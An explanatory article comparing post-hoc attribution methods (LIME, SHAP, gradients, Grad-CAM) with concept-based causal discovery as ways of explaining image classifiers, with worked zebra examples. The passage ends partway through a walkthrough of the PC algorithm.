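# Causal discovery and post-hoc attribution as explanations of image classifiers

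## The two kinds of explanation and the questions they answer

An image classifier is a trained model that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a class, such as "zebra", usually with a score. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make such models understandable to people, therefore often work post hoc, meaning that they take the finished model as it is and try to explain its behaviour. Two ways of doing this are attribution and causal discovery.

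Suppose a classifier outputs "zebra" for a photograph of a zebra standing in dry grass. An attribution method scores each pixel or region of the photograph for its contribution to the prediction. Well-known examples are LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods. The scores form a heatmap over the photograph, perhaps red on the head and flank and pale on the grass. Causal discovery starts from many photographs. Someone first records a set of concepts for each one, which are named features that a person can recognise, such as stripes or habitat. An algorithm such as PC or FCI then tests which of these variables are independent of each other and uses the results to build a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In this example, the user gets arrows from "stripes" and "habitat" to the class. Rawal, Raglin and colleagues compare these two kinds of output for tigers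 and zebras in *A Comparison of Causal Discovery and Explainable AI (XAI) for Image Datasets*.

The heatmap and the graph often answer different questions, even when both are offered as answers to "why zebra?", so it often makes little sense to ask which is better. Part of the difference is easy to miss because the arrows in the graph end at the word "class".

### Label and prediction

The label Y is the class recorded in the dataset, normally by a person. The prediction Ŷ is the class the model outputs. They are different variables with different causes, but it is easy to call both "the class" because they usually agree when the classifier is good.

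A classifier's prediction can differ from an image's label. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), Schrouff, Baur and colleagues tested a network trained on the public photograph collection ImageNet, and it ranked "zebra" first for 92% of a set of pictures labelled zebra. For the other 8%, an explanation of the label would not explain what the model did. Labels can also differ from zoological fact. The same researchers showed 40 photographs from the internet to 78 people who work in machine learning and asked whether each deserved the label "zebra". On ten of the pictures, fewer than 80% of them agreed, and they consistently denied the label to a zebra with polka dots.

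### Association, intervention and confounders

Two variables are associated when knowing one helps to predict the other. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. Association and intervention are the first two rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions about causes, which *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) illustrates with a heated apartment. On the first rung, we ask how likely the apartment is to be warm if we see that the heating is on. On the second, we ask how likely it is to get warm if we turn the heating on. The third rung is the counterfactual, where the apartment is warm and the heating was on, and we ask what it would have been like had we kept the heating off.

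The same steps apply to a picture. P(Ŷ = zebra | grass) is the share of grassy pictures that the model calls zebra, and P(Ŷ = zebra | do(grass)) is the share of pictures it would call zebra if someone put grass into them and changed nothing else. The two numbers can differ widely, usually because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other. For example, pictures taken on the savannah often contain both zebras and grass. If the classifier responds only to stripes, grass will still correlate with the prediction "zebra" across the dataset, but replacing the grass with a car park won't change the prediction.

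Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured an error of this kind in a setting where the right answer was clear. Each image held one red or green bar, and the class was the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical. They made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green, so colour predicted the class very well. With enough training data, the network still gave the same prediction when they flipped a bar's colour, so colour had no effect on the output. They then scored colour with TCAV, a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). An analyst using TCAV collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from random photographs. The score is the share of pictures for which a small step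 in that direction raises the output for the class. Colour scored 1.0, the maximum, which Goyal and colleagues attributed to the correlation between colour and class.

We also cannot assume that a classifier ignores the background. In the zebra network of Schrouff and colleagues, the animal and its stripes scored highest, but grassy fields also counted towards "zebra". Association alone cannot show whether a network uses the grass.

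Confounding is a problem for concepts much more than for pixels. After training, the pixels completely determine the output, so no hidden common cause can affect both, as Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) point out in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. Goyal and colleagues make the same point about explanations of a single image, with an exception for methods that fill in altered pixels using a model learned from data. Concepts such as stripes, grass and habitat can be confounded because they appear together in pictures for reasons outside the classifier.

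### Three questions

With these terms in hand, "why zebra?" splits into three.

1. What makes the animal a zebra in the world? The answer lies in ancestry and biology, and it would be the same if nobody had ever built a classifier.
2. What in this picture changes the model's output? If f(x) is the model's zebra score for picture x, and x′ is the same picture without its stripes, the effect of the stripes here is f(x) − f(x′).
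3. Which concepts change the model's output across many pictures? Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a concept C as E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]: the average score over images I when someone puts the concept in, minus the average when someone takes it out.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguishes questions about data, models and decisions. In this scheme, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision. The categories are harder to keep separate than they seem, because Karimi classifies LIME, SHAP and heatmaps as answering questions about the model, even though each score they give for an image applies only to that image.

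Attribution methods explain a classifier's prediction for a single image, but the contribution they assign to a feature need not be its causal effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, defines attribution as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature, and distinguishes this from how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. According to the survey, most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and these associations are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. If a heatmap marks an animal's flank in red, that is a reason to expect that changing the flank would change the output, but it does not establish that it would.

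The question causal discovery can answer depends on which variable the graph treats as the outcome. Sani and colleagues used the prediction Ŷ, together with concepts that people had recorded for each image, so their graph describes the model's behaviour across many images. If the outcome is the label Y instead, the graph describes the world, or at least the dataset's record of it, and the classifier plays no part. Rawal and colleagues drew a graph of this second kind, which is why it includes an arrow involving an animal's diet.

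### Why researchers turned to causal accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science had faced a related problem for decades. According to one influential twentieth-century view, we explain a fact by deriving it from laws and background conditions. But if we know the angle of the sun, we can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height or the height from the shadow, and only the first derivation explains anything. In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward responded with an account based on intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the account as saying that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values, where an intervention is an unconfounded manipulation that affects E only through C. Explaining something then means answering questions about what would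 have been different. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the reverse, because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow but lengthening the shadow would not change the pole.

The test also excludes irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth-control pills does not get pregnant, but he would not have got pregnant without them, so the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant. Likewise, the grass behind the zebra does not explain the output "zebra" if the model would have given that output without the grass.

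The direction of explanation can reverse for a classifier. In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, Buijsman (2022) imagines an algorithm that calculates a flagpole's height from its shadow, so the length of the shadow explains the output. Similarly, an animal has stripes because it is a zebra, but a classifier outputs "zebra" because the picture has stripes. An arrow from "stripes" to "zebra" therefore makes sense if "zebra" is the prediction, but is backwards if it is the species. The arrow could also be defended if "zebra" is the label, since an annotator sees the stripes before typing the word, but it would then describe how annotators behave.

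Causal explanation appealed to people who study classifiers because they wanted to distinguish features that affect a model's output from features that merely correlate with it. They could also intervene easily, since a researcher can edit a picture and run the model again in a moment. Practitioners in industry wanted the same thing. Sani and colleagues quote a chief scientist from a survey of practitioners: "Figuring out causal factors is the holy grail of explainability."

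Researchers have applied Woodward's account to both kinds of explanation, and it does not settle which to use. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) applies it to one image at a time, with the image's segments as causes and the classifier's probability as the effect. Biswas, Corti and colleagues cited Woodward in *CHIME* (2022) as their reason for running causal discovery on concepts. They had in mind errors such as a model misclassifying a bathroom with a big white sink because it has learned to associate "kitchen" with large white objects.

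Woodward's account requires a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect, which a single "what if" does not provide. Buijsman applies this to algorithms: an explanation of an output is a rule that reproduces it to within a chosen accuracy and also covers at least one input for which the output differs. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) shows what an explanation lacks without such a rule. Suppose Mr Jones learns that a salary of $35,000 would have changed the model's decision about him. He still does not know whether a smaller rise would have made any difference, or whether $34,000 would have been enough had he also enrolled on an MBA.

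### One prediction and general behaviour

Explanations differ in how general they are. Philosophers distinguish token-level explanation, which concerns a particular event, from type-level explanation, which concerns kinds of event. Researchers in explainable AI usually call these local and global. A heatmap is a local explanation, and a causal graph learned from many pictures is a global one.

Averaging heatmaps for individual images cannot explain a classifier's overall behavior, because the same pixel position can fall on an animal's flank in one photograph and on the sky in the next. Concepts are easier to compare across images. *OCCAM* (2026) removes one concept at a time from a picture, records the change in the prediction, and aggregates the changes over many pictures.

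A feature that matters for a class in general may not explain a particular prediction. In the scores of Schrouff and colleagues, stripes mattered more than the "horse" concept over 100 zebra pictures taken together. But in three pictures chosen to show the effect of distance, the "horse" concept counted for more when the animal was far away, and stripes gained importance as the camera came closer. An arrow from "stripes" to "zebra" can therefore be correct and still not explain why the model got a distant, greyish animal right. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (2026) returns to single images on the grounds that something else in the picture may hide or overshadow a feature that matters in general.

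Some evidence suggests that the difference matters to users. Schrouff and colleagues asked their 78 participants to guess, for each of the 40 photographs, whether the model would output "zebra". People with no explanation were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only the global concept scores and 82% for those who saw both global and local scores. No group saw local scores alone, so the experiment does not show whether the global scores added anything. The researchers acknowledge that the task also favoured local explanations, because it was about single pictures, many of which were unusual cases.

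### How an explanation can be wrong

An explanation of a classifier is faithful to the model if it shows what the model uses. A heatmap is unfaithful if it highlights a region that could change without affecting the output, or fails to highlight a region the output depends on. A causal graph is unfaithful if it has an arrow to the prediction from a concept that only shares a confounder with it, or lacks an arrow from a concept the model uses. A graph of the labels may be right about the dataset and still mislead anyone who takes it as a description of the model. Readers can also misread a heatmap because, as Biswas and colleagues note, highlighted regions still need interpretation. A red flank, for example, doesn't show whether the model used the stripes or the outline of the body.

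Researchers disagree about whether there is a correct answer against which to check an explanation. Many blame the disputes in explainable AI on the lack of one, but Karimi argues that the causal model of the system being explained is the correct answer and is just hard to obtain. Sani and colleagues, who did not know the true causal graph for their photographs and X-rays, suggest altering the images realistically and checking whether the predictions change as the learned graph implies. It is hard to alter only one feature, because removing a zebra's stripes, for example, also changes its colour and texture, and the model may be responding to those.

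## How attribution methods score an image

Attribution methods work with pixels or regions of the image, which avoids the difficulty of altering a single feature. Some change the pixels and run the classifier again, while others calculate how a very small change would affect the score. For example, the classifier might give the earlier photograph of the zebra in dry grass a score of 0.90 for "zebra".

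### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates the classifier near a single image with a model simple enough for people to understand. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

1. Cut the picture into super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
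2. Make many copies of the picture and grey out a random subset of the patches in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the class.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two pictures and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises the weighted squared differences between g and the classifier's scores.
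6. Read off the coefficients. Each wᵢ is the score of patch i.

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues limit how many patches can have a coefficient, allowing ten in their image example. There, Google's Inception network had ranked "electric guitar" first for a picture of an acoustic guitar, and the patches LIME selected suggested that the fretboard was the reason. The linear model can fit badly if patches interact strongly, so the researchers suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it with the explanation.

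### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are regions and the payoff is the classifier's score. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. With n regions, the Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what region i adds to the regions in S. The first is the probability that exactly those regions come before i if we reveal all the regions in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the region's average gain over all orders.

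Suppose we divide the photograph into two regions, the animal and the grass, and get these scores by greying them out:

| Visible regions | Score for "zebra" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Grass only | 0.20 |
| Animal only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Adding the animal first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60, a gain of 0.50. Adding it after the grass raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90, a gain of 0.70. The animal's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.60. The grass gains 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the scores of the full picture and the grey one.

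LIME gives slightly different numbers for the same four pictures. If each hidden region halves a picture's weight, the coefficients are about 0.63 for the animal and 0.23 for the grass. Before rounding, they add up to about 0.87 instead of 0.80. Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated this as a defect in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They required scores to add up to the output and to be zero for missing features. They also required that a feature's score never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They showed that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

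They also found weights that make a LIME-style regression return the Shapley values. These weights force the linear model to match the classifier exactly on the full image and on the image with every region hidden. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, uses a sample of the possible combinations of regions, because 15 regions have 32,768 combinations and 50 have more than a thousand trillion. SHAP defines v(S) as the classifier's average output over possible contents of the hidden regions, and the scores can depend on whether that average takes the visible regions into account.

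### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which the class score changes when only that pixel changes. One of the first attribution methods for deep networks, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), took the gradient's absolute value as the pixel's importance. The method takes little compute because one backward pass gives the gradients for all pixels, but the resulting importance maps are often noisy.

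A gradient also describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function of x that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives x no credit, although the output is 1 there and would be 0 at x = 0.

Their solution, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline picture x′, usually all black, and brightens it gradually into the actual picture x. It adds up the gradients along the way:

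IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

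Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both account for the whole change in the output, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half, because neither raises the output until the other has also changed from its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original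 uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four corrected sets of conditions.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) scores an image using values from inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of pattern detectors, and its last convolutional layer produces coarse grids called feature maps. Each map has high values where the network has detected a particular pattern. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each value in a map, then averages these gradients to get the map's weight. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to cover the image.

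Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their values are 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.8, and the heatmap highlights that position. At a position where their values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, which the method sets to zero. The user cannot distinguish this position, which counted against the class, from one that had no influence.

Many networks end by averaging each feature map and computing each class score as a weighted sum of the averages, with fixed weights. In such a network, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the values in its map sum to the class score, apart from a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map only rearranges the score, so it is not independent evidence about the decision.

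### What changes and what a zero means

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What a score of zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random sets of regions turn grey | The classifier and the visible regions | The region has no effect in the linear fit, or the fit left it out for brevity |
| Shapley values, SHAP | One region appears, in many different combinations | The other regions, within each comparison | The region's gains are all zero or cancel out |
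| Plain gradient | One pixel, by a tiny amount | All other pixels | A tiny change has no effect here, though a large one may |
| Integrated Gradients | All pixels together, from baseline to picture | The classifier and the two end pictures | The pixel matches the baseline, or its gradients along the path are zero or cancel out |
| Grad-CAM | Values in the last feature maps, by a tiny amount | The picture and the network's weights | The evidence at that position is zero or negative on balance |

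A pale patch on a heatmap is weak evidence that the classifier ignores that part of the image. For example, if grass raised the score by 0.10 when the animal was hidden and lowered it by 0.10 when the animal was visible, the two effects would cancel and the grass's Shapley value would be zero.

### Hiding a region is an intervention

Attribution methods that hide regions can find causal effects on the classifier's score. Greying out the grass and running the classifier again is the intervention do(grass = grey). In the example, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, and since pixels and output have no confounder, greying the grass caused the fall. The common criticism that attribution only finds correlations is therefore too broad. Kamakshi and Krishnan (2023), for instance, write in their survey *Explainable Image Classification* that most approaches highlight "correlational aspects".

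In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) black out the region where a concept appears, which they call an intervention, and record the drop in probability as a share of the original. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes replacing absent features with reference values as a "hard intervention", although it classifies most attribution methods as associational.

These descriptions are compatible because an attribution score can combine the effects of several interventions without matching any one of them. The Shapley value of the grass is 0.20, but greying the grass in the photograph lowers the classifier's score by 0.30. If SHAP fills the hidden part with content that is typical for the visible part, correlations in the dataset also affect the attribution score. A plain gradient describes the effect of a change too small to matter in practice. Grad-CAM is even further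 from the effect of a single intervention, since it averages gradients over a whole feature map before assigning scores to positions. So heatmaps can be based on real causal effects on the model's output, but the number on a region is usually not the effect of any particular change to that region.

### What to put in place of a hidden region

Pixels cannot be left empty, so a method that removes part of a photograph has to replace it with something. LIME used grey, Integrated Gradients usually starts from a black image, and other methods blur the region or paint in new content. The choice affects the result. If the classifier scores the original photograph 0.90 and the version with grey in place of the grass 0.60, it might score a version with blurred grass 0.80, because blurred grass still has the colour of a savannah. The measured effect of hiding the grass would then be 0.10 instead of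 0.30.

The problem is especially clear when an image of a zebra is scored against a black baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, which is zero for a black pixel, so the black stripes get no credit and the white ones may get a lot. A white baseline would reverse this. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) separate the choice of baseline from the choice of path. Changing the baseline changes the total that the scores have to explain, f(x) − f(x′), while changing the path between the same two images only moves credit between pixels.

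Filled pictures may also be unlike anything in the training data, such as a zebra with a grey rectangle for a body. Elisha and colleagues note that filling a region with one colour creates artificial edges. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the score may drop simply because the picture is so unlike the training data, in which case the drop is weak evidence of the region's importance in ordinary photographs.

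Realistic fills can hide a region's influence on the classifier because the generator reproduces correlations from its training data. If the grass around a zebra is removed, a generator trained on wildlife photographs will probably fill the gap with more grass. The picture then hardly changes, so the grass seems not to matter even if the classifier relies on it.

Kavak and Wachinger tested a related remedy, which uses image generators to choose both the baseline and a more natural path. The generated paths had no consistent advantage over straight lines. Averaging straight lines from 16 pictures of random noise ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. One of the seven was the correlation between the scores of a set of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed, which was 0.21 with noise and 0.02 with the black baseline. This is good evidence that the baseline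 matters but weaker evidence that noise is the right one, because tests that remove pixels must also fill the gaps, and Kavak and Wachinger filled them with the average colour of the training pictures. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports its comparisons separately for black, mean-coloured and blurred references, and the same method gets different results with each.

### How far the methods disagree

Because attribution involves so many choices, different methods often produce different heatmaps for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them conflict. The interviewees considered methods to be in conflict when they disagreed about which features ranked highest,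 the order of those features, or whether a feature counted for or against the class, but not when only the raw numbers differed.

The researchers then explained the predictions of ResNet-18, an ImageNet network, on 1,449 photographs. They compared methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, were nearly uncorrelated, at 0.001.

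Much of the agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP arose because they scored the same handful of regions and fitted the same kind of linear model. The gradient methods could disagree more easily because they ranked tens of thousands of individual pixels, and two maps can both favour the zebra's flank while ordering its pixels quite differently.

In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues found correlations that fell between these extremes, in a pattern that depended on the network. For each chest X-ray, they measured how strongly each method's heatmap concentrated on the chest, then correlated this number between methods.

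| Network | Grad-CAM and SHAP | LIME and SHAP | Grad-CAM and LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.08 to 0.22 | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.08 to 0.22 |

*For DenseNet-121, the range 0.06 to 0.45 covers both of LIME's pairings. For ViT-B/16, the range 0.08 to 0.22 covers both of Grad-CAM's.*

LIME disagreed with the other methods on the convolutional network, and Grad-CAM did on the transformer, so agreement can't identify two methods that are reliable on every network. These figures may even overstate the agreement, since two heatmaps can be equally concentrated on the chest but mark different lungs. Grad-CAM may have done poorly on the transformer because it relies on convolutional feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that several adaptations to transformers kept the name but computed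 something else, for example by applying gradients directly to the network's attention values.

Some disagreement between heatmaps comes from their texture. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM spreads similar scores over large areas because its feature maps are coarse, while LIME is noisier. It also found only moderate correlations between Grad-CAM maps from networks of different designs trained for the same task, much lower than between maps from networks of the same design. Two heatmaps may therefore differ because the networks use different parts of the picture.

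Methods can also agree almost completely. In an experiment in *Cluster Paths* (2025), a network had learned to rely on a coloured square in pictures of animals. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and two other methods put nearly all of their scores inside the square. When a network relies on a single strong cue in one small area, methods that divide credit differently have little room to disagree.

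When maps conflict, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. That is right for the model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, where both answers follow from the methods' definitions. It goes too far if a user reads the maps as predictions about what will happen when a region changes, because the user can change the region and see which map was wrong. The practitioners Krishna and colleagues surveyed rarely checked maps this directly. Of the 14 who met disagreement at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and another five had no way of resolving it.

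### Where, but not what

Even if every attribution method produced the same heatmap, it would not show which property of a region the classifier uses. Suppose one bird classifier uses only the shape of the wing and another uses only its pattern. Greying out the wing removes its shape, pattern and colour together, so both classifiers' scores fall and both heatmaps mark the wing in red. Dividing the image more finely would not solve this, because the pattern lies on the same pixels as the wing. To tell the classifiers apart, someone would have to change the wing's pattern without changing its shape, or vice versa.

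Heatmaps for different classes can also highlight much the same area. *CASE* (2025) compared the most important 5% of the heatmaps for a network's first and second choices of class, and found that Grad-CAM often failed to distinguish the two, especially on the ResNet and VGG networks. This may be a fault in the method, but a network could also use the same patch of flank in different ways as evidence for "zebra" and for "horse". We can't tell which explanation is right from the highlighted position alone.

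Some features are not confined to one region of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" by showing or hiding patches, because the tone is everywhere. ConEx is meant to supply the missing information with a separate heatmap for each named concept, such as "yellow beak". But it still measures a concept's influence by blacking out its region, which removes the beak's colour along with its shape.

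Location is most useful when the possible explanations lie in different parts of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, and 12 suggested that it might be using snow. That number rose to 25 after the students saw LIME's explanations, which showed that the background mattered more than the animal. But the classifier also predicted "wolf" when the bottom of the picture was light without any snow, and a heatmap would mark the same area in both cases.

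## How causal discovery is applied to image features

Causal discovery can distinguish a wing's shape from its pattern because it works with named concepts instead of image regions. Each concept is a separate variable, even when two concepts occupy the same pixels. However, someone has to choose the concepts and record them for every image, and the quality of these records limits the quality of the graph.

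### Why the variables are concepts

Images have far too many pixels for causal discovery to treat each one as a variable. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, which form more than 11 billion pairs. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) write in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* that the PC algorithm can handle up to tens of thousands of variables, and only if each has direct links to few others. Single pixels also mean little. Sani and colleagues point out that one pixel may add almost nothing to the output even though a pattern of many pixels determines it.

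Causal discovery is useful when P(Ŷ | X = x) and P(Ŷ | do(X = x)) might differ. For any whole picture x, they are equal because nothing confounds the pixels and the prediction, so there would be nothing to discover by applying it to raw pixels.

When an analysis replaces the picture with a few concepts, a concept can be associated with the prediction without causing it. Sani and colleagues assume that the prediction is roughly g(Z₁, …, Zₛ, ε), where each Z is a feature of the picture, g is a simpler function than the network and ε is random error. The researcher's table contains only some of these features. If the classifier uses stripes but nobody recorded them, the savannah setting in the earlier example becomes a hidden common cause of "grass" and the prediction, because it makes both grass and stripes more likely.

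### Earlier work on causes in images

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) showed how to build causal variables from pixels. They argued that pixels make up a feature such as a bar, as atoms make up a table, rather than cause it. They considered a behaviour T that a picture can trigger, such as a person's response. They defined its visual cause as the feature that groups pictures by P(T | man(I = i)), the probability of the behaviour after someone changes the picture to i and changes nothing else.

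In their main example, one hidden coin determines whether a picture contains a vertical bar, and a second determines whether it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour is more likely if the picture has a horizontal bar, and also if the first coin came up heads. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but only the horizontal bar causes it. The vertical bar predicts the behaviour because the first coin influences both, so drawing a vertical bar into a picture does not make the behaviour more likely.

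Chalupka and colleagues' Causal Coarsening Theorem reduces the number of experiments needed to find the visual cause. In almost all cases, pictures with the same observed probability of the behaviour also have the same causal effect, so one experiment per group of such pictures is enough. The researchers used the theorem to train a network to change the behaviour by editing a picture as little as possible. Its edits to the bar pictures failed almost 40% of the time at first and about 6% of the time after 20 rounds of experiments.

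Sani and colleagues considered this method for explaining classifiers and rejected it for two reasons. First, because nothing confounds the pixels and the prediction, the observed groups and the causal groups are identical, so the theorem adds nothing. Second, the method produces an edited picture, and the edits may not match any feature a person could name and look for in other pictures.

In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) looked for causes in photographed scenes. They trained a network to tell cause from effect on artificial scatterplots with known causes, and it then found the right direction for 79% of a benchmark of 100 real cause-and-effect pairs. They then used the network on photographs of 20 kinds of object to pick out, for each kind, image features that looked like causes of the object's presence, as asphalt is for cars, and features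 that looked like effects, as wheels are.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues expected the effects to lie mostly on the object itself, since many are parts of it. They tested this by blacking out the object and measuring how much each feature's score changed. In all 20 categories, the top 1% of apparent effects depended more on the object than the top 1% of apparent causes did. They put the probability of this happening by chance at about one in a million, but that figure treats the categories as independent when they all share the same 512 features. When they took the top 20% instead, the pattern held in 16 categories. Even if the signal is real, it concerns causes in the world, so learning that cars cause wheels to be present does not tell us whether a classifier uses wheels to recognise cars.

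### From pictures to a table

The 2020 proposal of Sani and colleagues kept the interest in causes but changed the target to the classifier's prediction. It needed no new algorithm:

1. Run the finished classifier on a set of pictures.
2. Make a table with one row per picture and one column per concept.
3. Add the prediction Ŷ as another column.
4. Forbid any arrow from Ŷ to a concept, since a picture's content can affect the output but not the reverse.
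5. Run a causal discovery algorithm on the table.
6. Draw rows at random, with replacement, to make new tables. Run the algorithm on each one and count how often each arrow appears.

The procedure needs only the model's predictions, so an auditor could apply it to a company's classifier without access to its internals. Sani and colleagues used 50 resampled tables for a bird classifier and 100 for a pneumonia classifier. They roughly measured confidence by the share of tables in which a concept came out as a cause or possible cause.

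Step 4 is right for the prediction but would often be wrong for the label, because pneumonia affects what an X-ray shows, while the classifier's output "pneumonia" does not. According to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the pixels always cause the prediction, but it rarely makes sense to say that they cause the true attribute. A researcher who mistakenly puts the label Y in the table would therefore also impose a false constraint.

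The concept values in step 2 can come from several sources. For the bird pictures, Sani and colleagues took 312 yes-or-no attributes that people had already marked and merged them into 26 concepts. For the X-rays, they used seven findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports.

Language models can also do the annotation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, use a language model to propose concepts and read their values from text or images. They then check how well the concepts predict a target, such as a diagnosis, and show the model the poorly explained cases so that it can propose better concepts. *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) also runs causal discovery on concepts that a model has annotated. Both take a recorded outcome as the target, so their graphs describe the world, but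 the same kind of annotation would work with the classifier's prediction, Ŷ, as the target. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *DKCD* that annotation errors carry over into the graph.

Rawal, Raglin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Discovery for Observational Image Datasets*, propose extracting features with a neural network, such as an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers. This avoids annotation, but the numbers need not correspond to anything a person recognises, so a causal arrow from one of them to a label such as "zebra" may explain very little.

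### How PC builds a graph

PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the simplest of the standard algorithms. It assumes that no two variables in the table share a cause that is missing from the table. The example below has the same structure as one in Glymour and colleagues.

Suppose the table records whether the camera was near or far, whether there was fog, whether stripes are visible, and the classifier's prediction. Suppose also that distance and fog each affect whether the stripes are visible, and that the classifier responds only to visible stripes. The PC algorithm has to infer these relationships from the table alone.

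**Connect everything.** PC starts with a line between every pair of variables, six in all, with no arrowheads.

**PC deletes lines between independent variables.** If photographers worked at all distances in all weathers, distance and fog are independent, so PC deletes the line between them. The other five pairs are associated. For example, suppose stripes are visible in 80% of near pictures and 20% of far ones, and the classifier outputs "zebra" for 90% of pictures with visible stripes and 10% of the rest. The classifier then outputs "zebra" for 74% of near pictures and 26% of far ones.

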